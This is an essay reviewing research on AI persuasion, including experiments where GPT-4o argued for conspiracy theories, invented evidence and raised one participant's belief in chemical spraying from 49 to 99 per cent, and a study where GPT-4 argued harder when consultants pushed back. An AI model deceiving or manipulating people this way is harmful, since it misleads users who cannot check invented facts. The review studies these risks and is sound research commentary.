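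*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can persuade people of a conspiracy theory as easily as it can talk them out of one. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for it or against it. The researchers allowed the model to lie. They compared participants' beliefs before and after the conversation, but had no control group that discussed something else.

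In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Their belief in a theory, on a scale from 0 to 100, started at about 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The two effects did not differ significantly in size, although an automated fact-check across the experiments rated 91 per cent of the theories false. Participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than those against them. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects in a second experiment with 814 people.

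One participant was 49 per cent confident that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supported the claim with invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99 per cent.

The true side had an advantage only in producing large shifts of belief. Belief moved by at least 40 points for 16 per cent of people who heard the case against a theory, but for only 7 per cent of those who heard the case in favour. Suppose the same rates held for arguments about drugs, with 16 per cent for the true side and 7 per cent for the false side, and that the adviser would argue for B whichever drug was better. If a committee member's credence in B rose by at least 40 points, she could treat the rise as evidence for B with a likelihood ratio of 16/7, or 2.3. If she had started at 0.3, she should settle at about 0.49, even if the argument had raised her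 credence to 0.8. If it had moved her by less than 40 points, the ratio would be 84/93, or 0.9, and she should settle at about 0.28, even if she felt slightly persuaded.

In a third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its arguments against the theories lowered belief by 11 points, about as much as before, but its arguments in favour now raised belief by only 4.6 points. With the ordinary model, 23 per cent of the claims made for a theory were clearly false, or about three per conversation. Under the new instruction this fell to 6 per cent, or fewer than one per conversation.

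The model could still make false theories more believable while telling the truth nearly all the time. Some of this effect may have come from the few false claims that remained, but an arguer can also mislead by choosing which true facts to mention, and a rule against lying doesn't prevent that. The rule also works only if whoever runs the model applies it, and a listener usually can't see what instructions a model has received. Some models may not need the rule. GPT-5.2, for example, almost always refused to argue for a conspiracy theory.

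### What happens when people try to check

After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that GPT-4o had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The person who had become 99 per cent confident about the planes dropped to 10 per cent. An opposing argument can clearly undo a lot of harm, but these people heard both a rebuttal and an admission of deception, and a dishonest arguer wouldn't provide either. The result fits the evidence that judges do better when they hear two opposing sides.

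An explanation could also help people catch a mistake, since it gives them something to check. Explanations had the opposite effect on Danry's headline readers, but Danry and colleagues cite work by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which explanations made people less likely to follow an AI system's wrong answers. The participants were solving mazes, and an explanation could make it easy to see that a suggested route was blocked. Headline readers can't check an explanation that easily, because they would have to look up the facts. Explanations therefore seem most useful when checking them is much easier than answering the question.

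In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely language models' answers were to be correct. People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This remedy depends on the model having a good estimate of its own accuracy and reporting it honestly.

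Questioning the model may not help people judge its answer either. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (2025), Randazzo and co-authors studied management consultants who used GPT-4 to solve a business problem. When consultants checked its output or pushed back, the model often argued more persuasively for its answer. The study covers one firm and a model from 2023, and newer models may respond differently.

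The hospital committee could easily misread the adviser's defence of its recommendation as a sign that the committee's objection was wrong. Suppose the adviser defends its recommendation against 90 per cent of mistaken objections and 80 per cent of correct ones. Its defence is then only weak evidence for the recommendation, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 (0.9/0.8), however many new arguments it contains. The committee would do better to take its objection to someone else.

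Some methods make people think before they see an AI system's answer. In one study that Danry and colleagues describe, people making decisions about healthy food had limited access to the system's recommendations. They relied on it less when it was wrong, but found the task more tiring. In another study, the system turned its information into questions for the reader. The questions made people better at recognising logically flawed statements than explanations did, even explanations from a system that was always right. They helped people judge reasoning, but people could not use them to check whether a clinical trial had happened.

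### Are people hard to fool?

Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argued in 2010 that people have "epistemic vigilance", a set of mental abilities for detecting unreliable information. People pay attention to whether a speaker seems competent and well-meaning, and to whether a message fits what they already believe. They suggested that these abilities evolved because people who believed everything they heard would have been easy to exploit. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier uses this idea to argue that people are much less gullible than commonly thought, and that most propaganda and advertising has little effect.

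Some experiments with AI support this view. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5, instead of only at the start and end. In 84 conversations they analysed, about half of the participants barely changed their opinions. The rest changed theirs substantially early on, then gradually went part of the way back.

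Moore and colleagues also found that GPT-5 was less persuasive in conversations where it appealed more to authority. This result comes from only 32 conversations and barely reached statistical significance, but the researchers found a similar pattern in 750 debates from an earlier study. Listeners may distrust such appeals, or the model may have used them more when it was already failing to persuade someone.

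People also respond to signs of bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics by arguing for views that economists agree on, with instructions not to make anything up. It was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. This also shows a weakness of vigilance, because suspicion of the source made people more likely to keep their mistaken beliefs.

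Readers can be vigilant only about what they can notice, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow, a claim that conflicts with something they know, or a speaker who belongs to a rival party. They can't see that a plausible figure about an unfamiliar subject is invented. This would explain why Danry's participants noticed some invalid explanations, while Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Vigilance may also explain some of the fading after several months, although people forget true information too.

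Vigilance may therefore protect the hospital committee somewhat against a bad inference, but very little against invented trial results. A fluent AI adviser also shows few of the signs that might expose a nervous or poorly prepared human liar.

### Whether persuasive AI threatens rationality

In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna asks whether there is anything wrong with AI persuasion even when it consists of real reasons and evidence. He sets aside lies and misuse, which are obviously worrying, and finds little support for the claim that it is irrational to let an AI system change your mind. If a chatbot gives someone good arguments about tax and she becomes less sure of her view, she is responding to evidence as she should. She often has to trust the chatbot's facts, but people also lie and make mistakes, and few of us have a well-informed friend to ask about every subject.

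The experiments partly support him, since people were also bad at noticing when human persuaders got facts wrong. But another of McKenna's arguments suggests a problem with his defence. He compares AI systems to the Sophists of ancient Greece, who taught argument for money and whose name came to mean clever, misleading reasoning. A chatbot will usually argue for whichever side its user requests, so McKenna calls it an "arguer for hire". If the hospital's adviser could have argued just as convincingly for drug A, being persuaded by its case for B would be a mistake, even if every reason in it were real. The committee could make use of the adviser's willingness to argue for anything by asking for the best case for each drug, but this could still go wrong if the adviser argues better for one drug or invents facts for both.

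McKenna draws a different lesson from the comparison with the Sophists. He imagines public debate as a "marketplace of arguments", which works well if it contains a fair sample of the arguments on each side. AI systems can produce huge numbers of arguments in minutes, and only a few companies have the resources to build the most capable systems. These companies could come to decide which arguments most people hear, even if they mean well and every argument is sound.

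When McKenna wrote, studies suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people, and he doubted that it would ever be much more so. The 2026 experiments are evidence against this, at least for text conversations. But the experiments support his view that quantity is more worrying than quality, because the models lost their advantage over coached debaters when they had to write as little and as slowly as people do. His concern about a few companies is harder to assess, because the 2025 study found that a small open model could match a version of GPT-4o at persuasion after some extra training. Persuasive AI may therefore be easier to obtain than he assumed.

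McKenna also considers an argument inspired by John Stuart Mill, who thought that people who know only their own side of a question don't really understand it. If people leave the work of finding and weighing arguments to AI, eventually nobody may understand the reasons for what everyone believes. McKenna is undecided about this argument because he can't see exactly why people would stop arguing for themselves. The experiments measured what people believed after a conversation, not whether they could still construct an argument a year later, so they don't settle the question.

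Finally, he argues that if a rule allowed AI persuasion only for true conclusions, people would disagree about whether a particular use followed it, because they disagree about what is true. He gives the example of a health service that uses chatbots to encourage vaccination. People who doubt the vaccine would see the chatbots as propaganda, however accurate they were. The instruction to use only accurate arguments has the same problem. It worked in the experiment because GPT-4o could usually identify false claims about well-known conspiracy theories. But whether drug B is better than drug A is an open question, so a model given that instruction may be unable to determine which arguments are accurate.
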